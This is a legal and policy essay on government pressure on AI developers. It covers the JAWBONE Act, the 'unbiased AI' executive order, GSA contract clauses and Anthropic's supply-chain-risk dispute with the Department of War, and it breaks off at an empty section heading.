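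Damages compensate for past harm, so a plaintiff who seeks them does not have to show that another threat is likely. Section 1983, a federal statute from 1871, lets people sue state and local officials for damages for violating their constitutional rights. The resident could use it against the governor's chief of staff, but the award might be a single dollar because an evasive answer about a flood causes almost no financial loss. Congress has never passed an equivalent for federal officials, and the Supreme Court has refused to create one for First Amendment claims. Lakier considers this a serious gap, because the harm from federal jawboning is usually over by the time victims learn of it, and they can ask only for an injunction.

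Even state officials rarely pay damages, because qualified immunity protects them unless earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. The NRA's case ended in dismissal for this reason, even though the NRA had won an important ruling in the Supreme Court. In *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025), the Second Circuit accepted that officials had long known they could not coerce a private party into suppressing speech. But it held that in 2018 no law had clearly applied this rule to a regulator who acted against the business conduct of third parties, here the insurers, rather than against anyone's expression. The Supreme Court declined to review this decision on February 23, 2026, almost eight years after the NRA sued in May 2018, so the NRA could collect nothing from Vullo for the alleged violation.

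Officials who pressured insurers in the same way today would have a weaker qualified immunity defense, because the 2024 decision applied the rule to such pressure. An official who pressed an AI developer could still plausibly argue that the law was not clearly established, because no higher court has decided whether a chatbot's answers are speech. That defense would be much weaker if the official had demanded a change to the developer's published specification, which is plainly speech. Qualified immunity does not prevent injunctions, so the developer could still get an order against future threats.

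### What Lakier proposes

Lakier concludes that better rules from judges cannot solve the problem because it seldom reaches court. She would require officials, including state officials, to disclose their contacts with companies that carry speech, and suggests that lawmakers could require the same of the companies. She would let victims of pressure by federal officials collect damages. She also recommends internal rules such as the FBI's 2024 guidelines, under which agents should make clear to platforms that their advice is not an order. Perhaps most important, in her view, legislators could reduce the discretion that makes threats believable, such as the FCC's broad power over broadcast licenses.

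Disclosure by companies would help AI users most, because only the developer knows whether a phone call led to a training change, but it is also the most legally difficult of these ideas. a16z warns that courts might strike down a law requiring companies to disclose controversial information about how they train models, since the law would itself compel speech. A duty to report only that an official had asked for a change would be easier to defend, because the company would be stating a fact about the government rather than giving an opinion. Reducing officials' discretion would also limit pressure that nobody records, but the federal government has many ways to hurt an AI developer, and Congress would have to narrow them one at a time.

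### The JAWBONE Act

Lakier thought federal lawmakers were unlikely to act soon, but the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), which Senators Cruz and Wyden introduced in June 2026, adopts some of the same ideas. As introduced, the bill would prohibit federal agencies and employees from coercing, or trying to coerce, broadcasters, online services and AI providers into changing content. Its definition of coercion includes implying that an unfavorable action is possible. Judges would consider much the same factors as in *Vullo*, plus new ones such as whether the official spoke privately, whether the official said the message had no legal force, and whether the company went against its own policies.

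The bill would bar coercion aimed at "adding, altering, or removing information generated or provided by" an AI system. For online services, it would also bar coercion aimed at changing a company's content policies, but it omits this for AI. A threat meant to change a model specification would probably still count if the purpose was to change the system's answers, but a threat about a usage policy, which governs customers, might not.

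The bill also defines "information" as lawful expression that the First Amendment protects, so a court that held chatbot output is not speech could find that the ban on coercion does not cover it. The bill's findings say that AI providers have a right to independent editorial judgment, which would help a plaintiff, but findings don't bind a judge on a constitutional question.

Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for compensatory damages, legal fees and an injunction, and state attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. The government would pay for an employee's defense and any award unless the employee had acted willfully and wantonly. Officials could not claim immunity on the grounds that they believed the speech was unprotected. The provision most useful to chatbot users would let a judge give the plaintiff 30 days, and then up to 30 more, to collect documents that might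 answer a government motion to dismiss.

Cruz overstated the bill's effect when he said it would give standing to people who believe officials harmed their speech, because standing is a constitutional requirement that Congress cannot waive. A user would still have to trace the changed answer to an official. The bill would make this easier, partly through a public database of what officials say to these companies about content, including the policies that govern it. Agencies would have to report new communications, including phone calls, at least every 120 days. But the database would omit the companies' responses and classified material. It would also depend partly on employees reporting their own communications, and someone who has just made a threat is unlikely to report it.

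The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 18 votes to 10 on September 16, 2026. *US Senate panel approves bill to bar government officials from pressuring networks* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that day that the bill still had to pass the House and the full Senate, which had set no date for a vote.

### Would the bill deter useful contact?

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to remove AI providers from the bill's disclosure rules. According to Roll Call's *Push to restrict 'jawboning' advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026), she gave the example of an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. The bill exempts lawful investigations and law enforcement, but Cantwell said this would not help the employee because there are no federal standards for AI. The amended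 version limits that exemption to federal law, while the original also covered state law. Cruz disagreed with Cantwell's reading but promised to work with her on how the bill applies to AI. The committee rejected her amendment by 15 votes to 13.

Cantwell's example is weaker than it sounds, because a request without a threat is not coercion under the bill, and detailed instructions for enriching uranium may not be protected speech. But the employee can't be sure of either point when writing the email, and because the bill covers an implied possibility of unfavorable action, a cautious agency lawyer might advise against sending the email. a16z supports the bill but also wants to preserve this kind of contact, and notes that startups, which rarely hear from the government, may benefit from it most.

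The bill addresses some of this by counting useful facts and a statement that the message has no legal force in the official's favor. Publication is a harder problem for safety warnings. If an agency tells a developer which questions get its model to explain a dangerous process, a public summary could help other people find those questions. The bill allows redactions under Freedom of Information Act exemptions, so this should be manageable, though somebody would have to review each entry carefully.

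The bill's larger weakness is that it applies only to federal agencies and employees. It would not reach the governor's chief of staff, Missouri's letters about the ranking of presidents or the prosecutors' letter about guns, and it probably would not reach members of Congress. A company threatened by Missouri's attorney general could not sue over the threat under the bill, even though the attorney general could use it to sue a federal official. The bill also exempts an agency's directions about its own use of an AI system, so federal buyers could still tell a developer how the models they pay for should answer.

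## Conditions attached to government purchases of AI

The bill's exemption for an agency's own AI systems reflects an older principle that a government may choose what it pays for. The governor who disliked the chatbot's answer about the flood could buy a chatbot for the state's website and specify that it decline to rate officials. Its replies would be government speech, and the developer could still sell other customers a model that does rate them.

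The purchase becomes a constitutional problem if it also changes what everyone else gets, because the governor would then have bought something that the chief of staff could not lawfully obtain with a threat. The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions is meant to distinguish such purchases from those that affect only what the government itself gets. The Supreme Court developed much of the doctrine in cases about health programs.

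### The clinic and the pledge

*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) concerned federal grants for family planning clinics. Regulations barred staff in the funded projects from counseling patients about abortion or referring them for one, but allowed them to refer pregnant patients for prenatal care. Doctors and clinics argued that the government was favoring one opinion. The Supreme Court upheld the rules by five votes to four, reasoning that the government had chosen to pay for one activity and not another. A clinic could still offer abortion counseling if it used other money and kept that work physically and financially separate from the funded project.

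The Court, however, struck down a funding condition in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups that received money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of the groups worked with prostitutes and feared that such a statement would make that work harder. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a six-to-two majority that Congress may specify the activities it wants to pay for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the program. The required policy affected speech outside the program because an organization can't profess a belief while spending federal money and abandon it in its other work.

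The government had suggested that the groups could set up separate affiliates that took no pledge. Roberts thought this would not help. If the public connected the affiliate with the group, the group would look hypocritical, and if the public did not, the affiliate would not be expressing the group's view. Separation had worked in *Rust* because the condition applied to a project, not to the beliefs of the organization running it. This difference matters for AI because a developer that can sell two versions of a model still can't sincerely hold two opposite opinions.

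Roberts also admitted that the line is hard to draw, partly because the government can always define a program broadly enough to include the condition it wants. A separate rule against retaliation protects a contractor's own public statements, and Anthropic relies on it in its dispute with the Department of War.

### The order and its two principles

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". One of them, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

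Under "ideological neutrality", the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model therefore complies if it writes a speech in favor of affirmative action at a user's request, but not if it adds the same opinions to a summary of a budget report without explaining why.

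The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies spend money. OMB had to allow for technical limitations and let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their ideological judgments. Vendors could do this with their system prompts, model specifications or test results, and would not have to hand over their model weights. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) explains that if an agency cancels a contract over a violation the vendor had reasonable time to fix, the vendor must pay to remove the model.

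### What vendors have to disclose

OMB issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memorandum M-26-04, 2025), on December 11, about three weeks after its 120-day deadline. The memorandum restates both of the order's principles but omits the words "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas" in the second. An agency lawyer deciding what counts as a dogma can still look to the order's example, because a memorandum cannot amend a president's order, even though the shorter wording sounds more evenhanded.

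The memorandum covers any language model that an agency buys, whatever the agency uses it for, and requires agencies to ask every vendor for a minimum set of materials:

- the developer's usage policy;
- a model, system or data card, a summary of how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests;
- guides and tutorials for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

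An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, for example if the public will talk to the model directly. The enhanced list includes training steps that affect factual accuracy, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of tests for political bias. It also includes system prompts, especially the instructions for questions where reliable information is contradictory or open to interpretation. Agencies should avoid asking for model weights where they can.

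Large developers already publish much of this material, so the memorandum mostly requires transparency. One item on the enhanced list, less obviously connected with neutrality, lets agencies ask about any change a developer made to comply with the rules of a government other than the federal one, such as a state law on discriminatory algorithms or a European regulation. The memorandum does not direct agencies to reject models for such changes, but an official who disliked a state's law could use the answer to favor a vendor that had ignored it.

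OMB also told agencies to write the disclosure requirements into contracts as "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. The word "material" matters because the False Claims Act lets the government recover triple damages from contractors that knowingly submit false claims, if the falsehood is material to payment. A vendor that promises neutrality while knowing that its model leans one way could owe far more than the cost of removing the model.

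The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. It expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The order has no expiry date.

### The license for "any lawful" use

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which other agencies buy, so its standard terms reach much of the government. It published a draft clause for AI in March 2026, the month after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have overridden conflicting vendor terms, barred a vendor's system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies, and given the government an irrevocable license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". The law firm Venable's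 *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic had objected to the same condition in its dispute with the Department of War.

Four civil liberties groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology, EFF, EPIC and the Protect Democracy Project, asked GSA to revise or strike the license term (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2026). They pointed to a contradiction in the draft, which forbade refusals based on a vendor's policies but exempted vendors from retraining their models. Many refusals come from training, so a vendor might be unable to remove them without retraining. The groups predicted that some vendors would strip out safeguards and that the responsible ones would stop selling to the government.

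These are good objections to the license as policy, but they do not make it an unconstitutional condition. The term covered only the government's own use, and a vendor could have kept its policy for every other customer. Under *Rust*, an agency may insist on a tool that performs any lawful task, just as a vendor may refuse to sell one. The civil liberties groups' best constitutional argument would be that the vendor could not remove trained refusals for the government without removing them for everyone, a version of the single-model problem discussed below.

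GSA dropped the "any lawful" license and the ban on refusals in a revised draft published on June 17. The new license covered only the purposes in the contract and the features that the vendor already sold commercially, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The license was still irrevocable, and the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that this might prevent a vendor from cutting off a customer that misused its product.

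### How the neutrality terms changed

The June draft narrowed the license but tightened the neutrality terms. GSA cut those terms back sharply in the final clause, released at the end of September.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows both principles | Ensure that it follows both principles | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
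| Ban on ideological slant | Yes, with DEI as the example | Yes, without the example | Removed |
| Government tests | On the government's own benchmarks, with no duty to disclose them | Unannounced, on benchmarks disclosed only if the government relies on bias to take action against the vendor | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
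| Vendor's share of removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

The March draft was also stricter on vendors than the order. It banned all intentional ideological judgments, whereas the order made an exception for those that the user asks for or can see. The draft also required documents, but only as evidence of compliance, so a vendor that relied on the order's promise that disclosure would be enough could have broken the contract. The draft required neutrality while calling one side's ideas dogma, and the Center for Democracy & Technology and its partners argued that no company could do both.

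Vendors disliked the June draft's unqualified duty to "ensure" neutrality even more. The Business Software Alliance said that nobody can guarantee factual accuracy because language models are probabilistic, that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" do not translate into technical measures, and that vendors could not build to a standard the government kept secret. A coalition of contractors told GSA that companies that only resell or operate someone else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which sells data software to the government, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

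Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, defended the proposal in NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban*. He said the government was only laying down ground rules in advance and that the companies "totally understand what the contract means". He asked whether an AI would give him the same information as a textbook. That standard is workable for the boiling point of water, but textbooks differ on the causes of the Civil War. Thayer conceded that the government needed to do more work on how to enforce neutrality.

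The final clause took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's usual regulations that remains binding policy until the agency withdraws it or writes it into a formal rule. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that officials can also add the clause to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to its main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

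The order still requires agencies to buy only models that follow both principles, even though the standard contract no longer obliges vendors to deliver neutrality. Two remaining contract terms help agencies meet that requirement. Vendors must still provide documentation related to the principles on request, and the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase it has not defined. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that the phrase could be code for rejecting a vendor over content that officials have decided to call ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also thought an official could still coerce a vendor, but that the shorter clause gave officials fewer opportunities to do so than the drafts had.

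### Whether the order buys a product or a viewpoint

Rozenshtein (2025), in *Evaluating the "Woke AI" Executive Order*, argues that the order is probably constitutional even if the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. He treats its two principles as product specifications that apply only to the models the government buys, not to the rest of the vendor's business, and so considers them permissible under *Rust*. He also thinks they are easy to meet, because a vendor can comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing documents that companies such as Anthropic and xAI already publish in part.

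Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts urged the companies to fight the order. In letters quoted in *Trump’s order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says*, he wrote that Republicans were "using state power to pressure private companies to adopt certain political viewpoints". In his view, the order gave companies a financial reason to keep their chatbots from upsetting the administration.

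Markey is right about the incentive, but the grants in *Rust* also gave clinics a financial reason to stop discussing abortion. The Court answered that clinics could keep discussing it with other money. Markey also needs to show that the order affects what companies say to people other than the government. Otherwise, his argument would also prevent a new administration from replacing a staff training course whose politics it disliked.

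In *Trump’s Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*, the R Street Institute agrees with Rozenshtein that the order is unlikely to conflict with the First Amendment. Its argument is shorter than his, relying on the fact that the order does not directly regulate how companies produce or use models. That can't be enough, because the Court struck down the anti-prostitution pledge even though it did not directly regulate anyone either. A group could avoid the pledge by giving up the money.

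A better criticism of the order is that it is not neutral. Its opening section condemns critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in Jewish World Review, said the order rules out some left-leaning views and no right-leaning ones. He suspected that officials would call any information about transgender care "woke", which is itself a point of view. Rozenshtein agrees that the mention of DEI shows the administration's preoccupations, and notes that the opening section criticizes left-wing excesses in earlier models but does not mention Grok's "MechaHitler" episode.

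The order's one-sidedness does not make it unconstitutional, because the rules upheld in *Rust* were also one-sided, and a government may buy a tool that reflects its outlook for its own staff to use. But it is harder to believe an official who says a vendor failed a neutrality test when the order itself is one-sided. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court allowed a federal arts agency to consider "decency" in awarding grants, despite the word's vagueness, because the government was paying artists and not punishing them. It warned that the case would be different if the agency used such subjective criteria to penalize disfavored viewpoints. The same concern applies to the order. An agency could lawfully require a model that does not volunteer opinions, but a vendor would have a much stronger case if the agency failed only models that volunteered left-wing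 opinions.

Rozenshtein's idea of "weak" neutrality suggests a fair test. He accepts that no model can be free of values, since every choice of training data and feedback builds some in, but he thinks the government can reasonably ask for a model that takes no firm, unsolicited stance on contested issues, at least without telling the user. An agency could test this by asking a model to summarize reports on topics that divide the parties and counting how often it adds an opinion not in the report. The topics would need to include some likely to offend each party. The agency could publish the method but withhold the individual questions so that vendors couldn't train on them.

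The June draft was harder to defend than the order Rozenshtein analyzed in August 2025. He had relied on the order's low bar, but the draft replaced disclosure with a duty to ensure neutrality, enforced by tests vendors could not see in advance. The final clause is closer to the product specification he described. He also cautioned that his favorable view depended on the government following its own rules and not using its purchasing power to punish companies it considered too left-wing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, told NOTUS that the ambiguity was probably deliberate because it lets officials exert control without pushback. GSA's cuts to its own clause weaken that theory, though the agency left "unsolicited ideological content" undefined, which supports it.

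### If the developer can afford only one model

Even a modest contract condition can affect the public if the vendor sells only one model. Suppose a small developer runs a single chatbot for everyone. Federal agencies offer it a contract that would earn $4 million a year, on condition that the model stop volunteering criticism of public officials. A separate government version would cost $6 million a year to train, test and maintain. Changing the model for everyone would cost the company $1 million in lost users.

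The company can refuse the contract and gain nothing, build a second version and lose $2 million, or change its only model and gain $3 million. It will change its only model, so people who have never dealt with a federal agency will also get a more deferential chatbot. No official asked for the public version to change, and the contract does not mention it.

A developer will tend to apply the government's terms to its public product when the revenue it would lose from public users is smaller than both the value of the contract and the cost of a second version. It will lose the least revenue when users don't notice the change. A chatbot that began praising the president in every answer would drive people away, but one that became less forthcoming about officials probably would not. The arrangement is therefore most likely to spread the changes that users are least able to detect and challenge.

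Rozenshtein considers this the best argument against the order and sees two ways to make it under *Alliance for Open Society*. If a chatbot's answers are the developer's speech, the government has used its money to change what the developer says to the public. If they are not, the government may still have interfered with the public's right to receive them.

The closest precedent is probably *FCC v. League of Women Voters of California* (1984). Congress had barred public broadcasters that accepted federal grants from airing editorials. Even a station that got only 1% of its income from those grants could not air any, because the law gave it no way to pay for them with private donations. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, but said the law would have been valid if stations could have set up affiliates to editorialize with private money.

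The small developer would compare itself to the station with the 1% grant. The government would answer that Congress prevented the stations from separating their activities, while the AI contract doesn't stop a developer from selling a second model. It would also cite *Rust*, in which the Court upheld the separation requirement even though separate rooms, staff and records cost money. A recipient that finds separation too expensive can turn down the grant.

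The government has the stronger argument if the developer objects only to the cost. Otherwise a contract term's constitutionality would depend on each vendor's budget, and a startup could successfully challenge a specification that a large company would have to accept. The startup would have a stronger claim if the terms themselves prevented it from separating its government work from its other work, or made doing so much more expensive.

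GSA's March draft gave the government exclusive use of any model that a vendor customized for it. A vendor that fine-tuned a neutral version for agencies could not have sold that version to a bank or a school to recover some of the cost. But vendors would have kept their rights in anything they developed before the contract, so a vendor that had already made its general model acceptable to the government would have been better off. This result is perverse because the exclusivity rule would also have kept the government's version away from the public.

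The other problem was that the benchmarks were secret. A developer that doesn't know what a test measures can't reliably tune a separate version to pass it, and may decide that the safest way to pass is to steer all its products away from anything an official might call ideological. The final clause still allows the government to choose what it tests for.

Courts could most easily strike down a contract that expressly covered the vendor's public products. If an agency refused to buy from a developer unless the developer's consumer chatbot stopped criticizing officials, it would be using money to control speech outside the program, much as Congress did with the pledge. The same would be true if the agency demanded that the company adopt the government's view of DEI in its general model specification. Letting the company keep a second model that behaved differently wouldn't solve the problem,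 because the specification states the beliefs of the company as a whole.

### Whether separate versions solve the problem

Rozenshtein argues, in response to the single-model problem, that developers can fine-tune different versions of one base model for different customers. He reads the order as covering values that developers deliberately add during fine-tuning, not those a model picks up from its training data, because it prohibits *intentionally* encoding ideological judgments. He concedes that separate versions still take some work.

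How well this answer works depends on which part of the model the contract affects. A system prompt for government users costs almost nothing, and OMB's memorandum lists customizable system instructions among the controls an agency may ask about. An agency that dislikes unsolicited opinions could instruct its own copy not to offer any. Fine-tuning a separate version costs more, but the largest developers can manage it, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Training data is much harder to separate, because few companies could afford to train a second base model for one customer.

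The June draft went further than Rozenshtein's reading of the order. Jenner & Block notes that the draft listed the selection of training data among the ways a vendor might introduce ideological dogma, along with fine-tuning, system prompts and reference documents. A vendor accused of choosing slanted data could not have fixed the problem for the government alone. The final clause drops that ban but still calls for reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model for accuracy and objectivity. A developer that reads "train" to include the choice of data may change the training data for all its users.

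Separate versions also don't help companies that sell other developers' models. Agencies often buy AI through resellers or as part of a larger software package, and OMB accepts that these vendors depend on the original developer's cooperation. A reseller that can't retrain a model can only choose one that is likely to pass. The developer will then lose sales without having signed a government contract, and its natural response is to adjust the general product that every reseller carries. A system prompt could again solve much of this problem if agencies accepted it as compliance.

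A developer that can easily afford a second version might still decide that it is not worth the trouble. Anex-Ries told NOTUS that companies required to change a system for the government may not want to maintain a separate one for consumers. In July 2025, soon after Trump signed the order, the civil rights advocate Alejandra Montoya-Boyer predicted in WCCB Charlotte's *Trump’s order to block ‘woke’ AI in government* that the order would have "massive influence" because technology companies were already giving in to the administration elsewhere. These are predictions. Proving that a public model changed because of a contract would require the kinds of evidence that a jawboning plaintiff needs, plus reliable measurements of how the model's answers shifted.

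Developers have a reason besides money to keep one model, because officials use the public chatbots too. A developer might sell agencies a scrupulously neutral version and still worry that a senior official will see the consumer version give an unflattering answer about the president. If an agency canceled a contract for that reason, it would be punishing speech outside the program, even though the version it bought had no fault. The developer would have a good claim, but it would have to prove the agency's motive, and the final clause allows the government to suspend a model at any time.

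For most large developers, offering the government a separate version probably answers the constitutional objection to the order as written. It is a weaker answer for small developers and resellers, and it does not protect against an official who cares about what the public hears. GSA could reduce the remaining risk with little effort when it turns the clause into a formal rule. It could state that the neutrality terms apply only to the system delivered to the government, so that vendors could leave their public versions unchanged. It could also accept a government-specific system prompt as compliance and define "unsolicited ideological content" in terms that vendors could test for themselves.

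The government has little practical reason to refuse commercial models. In October, GSA expanded a deal that gives agencies a 40% discount on Claude models with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Agencies also benefit because developers spread the cost of building commercial models over millions of other customers. If contract terms push developers to build special versions for the government, developers may update those versions less often, a risk the Business Software Alliance raised about the June draft's ownership rules. Officials who want both the newest commercial model and control over its politics will be tempted to ask for changes to the version everyone uses.

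## Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War over usage limits

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, use Claude for every lawful purpose, and the government stopped doing business with the company. Two federal courts have reviewed the penalties and disagree about the reason for them. A trial judge in California found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public. An appeals court in Washington found that the department had acted because Anthropic turned down a contract term, which the First Amendment allows. The disagreement affects how much officials can get from other developers by writing a demand into a contract.

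### Two limits and a deadline

The two sides dispute few of the facts, which Judge Rita Lin set out in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

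These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, because it could not see the department's prompts or alter a model already running on the department's systems.

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Department of War discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department to include similar language in all its contracts for AI services. (The General Services Administration put the same idea into its March draft clause and later dropped it.) Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two.

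Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations. Amodei considered Claude too unreliable to carry out lethal attacks on its own, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

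Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject in a *New York Times* interview in February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how both threats could be sincere, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it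 was indispensable. Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that access.

### The posts and the designations

President Trump announced the penalty on Truth Social the next afternoon. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave departments that already depended on it six months to stop. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

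A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". He wrote that its real aim was to "seize veto power" over military operations. He directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, that ban would have stopped a caterer on a military base from using Claude for bookkeeping.

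The formal paperwork followed. Anthropic received two letters on March 4, each invoking a different statute, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The statutes have similar purposes but define the risk differently:

- Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" the system.
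- Section 4713 of Title 41, from a 2018 law on supply chain security, is available to the head of any agency. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its use, among other things.

Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, whereas trial courts can hear challenges under section 3252. Anthropic therefore sued in both courts on March 9. The department had already ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days.

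### How retaliation claims work

A retaliation claim can succeed even if the plaintiff had no right to what the government took away. A city does not have to hire any particular house painter, but it may not drop one for writing a letter against the mayor. In the western states, where Judge Lin sits, the plaintiff must show three things:

- The plaintiff engaged in protected speech.
- The government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak.
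- The speech was a substantial motivating factor in the response.

The government can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action even if the speech had not occurred. Proving that it lawfully could have done so is not enough, because officials often have a good reason available that they did not act on.

Courts give the government more leeway to penalize speech when it acts as an employer, because a manager can have a legitimate reason to care what the people doing the work say in public. A hospital, for instance, could reasonably drop a public relations firm that disparaged its surgeons. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had dismissed a teacher for a letter to a newspaper about how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher but said that judges should balance an employee's interest in speaking on public matters against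 the government's interest in providing services efficiently. It extended this approach to contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), after a Kansas county ended its contract with a trash hauler who had criticized the commissioners.

Neither test protects a contractor who won't do the job. Suppose the hauler refuses to collect trash on Saturdays and, on the same day, attacks the commissioners in the newspaper. The county may replace him for refusing the Saturday work but not for criticizing the commissioners, so if it does replace him, a court has to determine which was the reason.

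### Judge Lin's finding of punishment for criticism

Judge Lin provisionally blocked the penalties in March. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on its retaliation claim without a trial, because she thought the undisputed evidence was enough to decide it.

The government argued that speech connected with contract negotiations is not protected. Judge Lin disagreed, citing a Supreme Court decision on public employee unions that treated contract bargaining as a matter of great public concern. She also cited *Vullo*, in which the Court rejected a similar argument about business relationships. In her view, Anthropic was speaking whenever it told the department or the public what its limits were and why it had them.

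The government did not dispute that its response would discourage speech. More than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company estimated that the full penalties would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

Judge Lin concluded that the public dispute was the principal reason for the designation. She relied partly on the posts, which attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology the day after Amodei's public refusal. She also relied on a four-page memo by Michael, the only analysis behind the designation. Michael wrote that the risk had grown from a "potentially manageable" negotiation into an unacceptable threat, partly because Anthropic was using the talks for "public relations" and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin's reading is somewhat generous to Anthropic, because Michael also listed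 the company's terms of service, its alleged wish to approve operational decisions and its questions about a military operation. But he did treat criticism in the press as a reason to classify a company as a security risk, which officials rarely do in writing.

The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Judge Lin found several facts that did not fit this account. Officials had worked with the same limits for two years without calling them a risk. On the morning of March 4, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract language, "I think we are very close here." The White House later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a powerful new model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

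The memo's main technical claim also failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a deployed model, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government's lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only their claim that Anthropic could not be trusted.

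Judge Lin declined to apply the *Pickering* balance because officials had gone well beyond ending a contract by barring Anthropic from every agency and ordering private companies to stay away from it. She added that the government would lose under *Pickering* too, since a ban that covered agencies with no security role could hardly be a measure against sabotage. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

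Her ruling does not make the department buy Claude. She wrote that it may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

### The government's case

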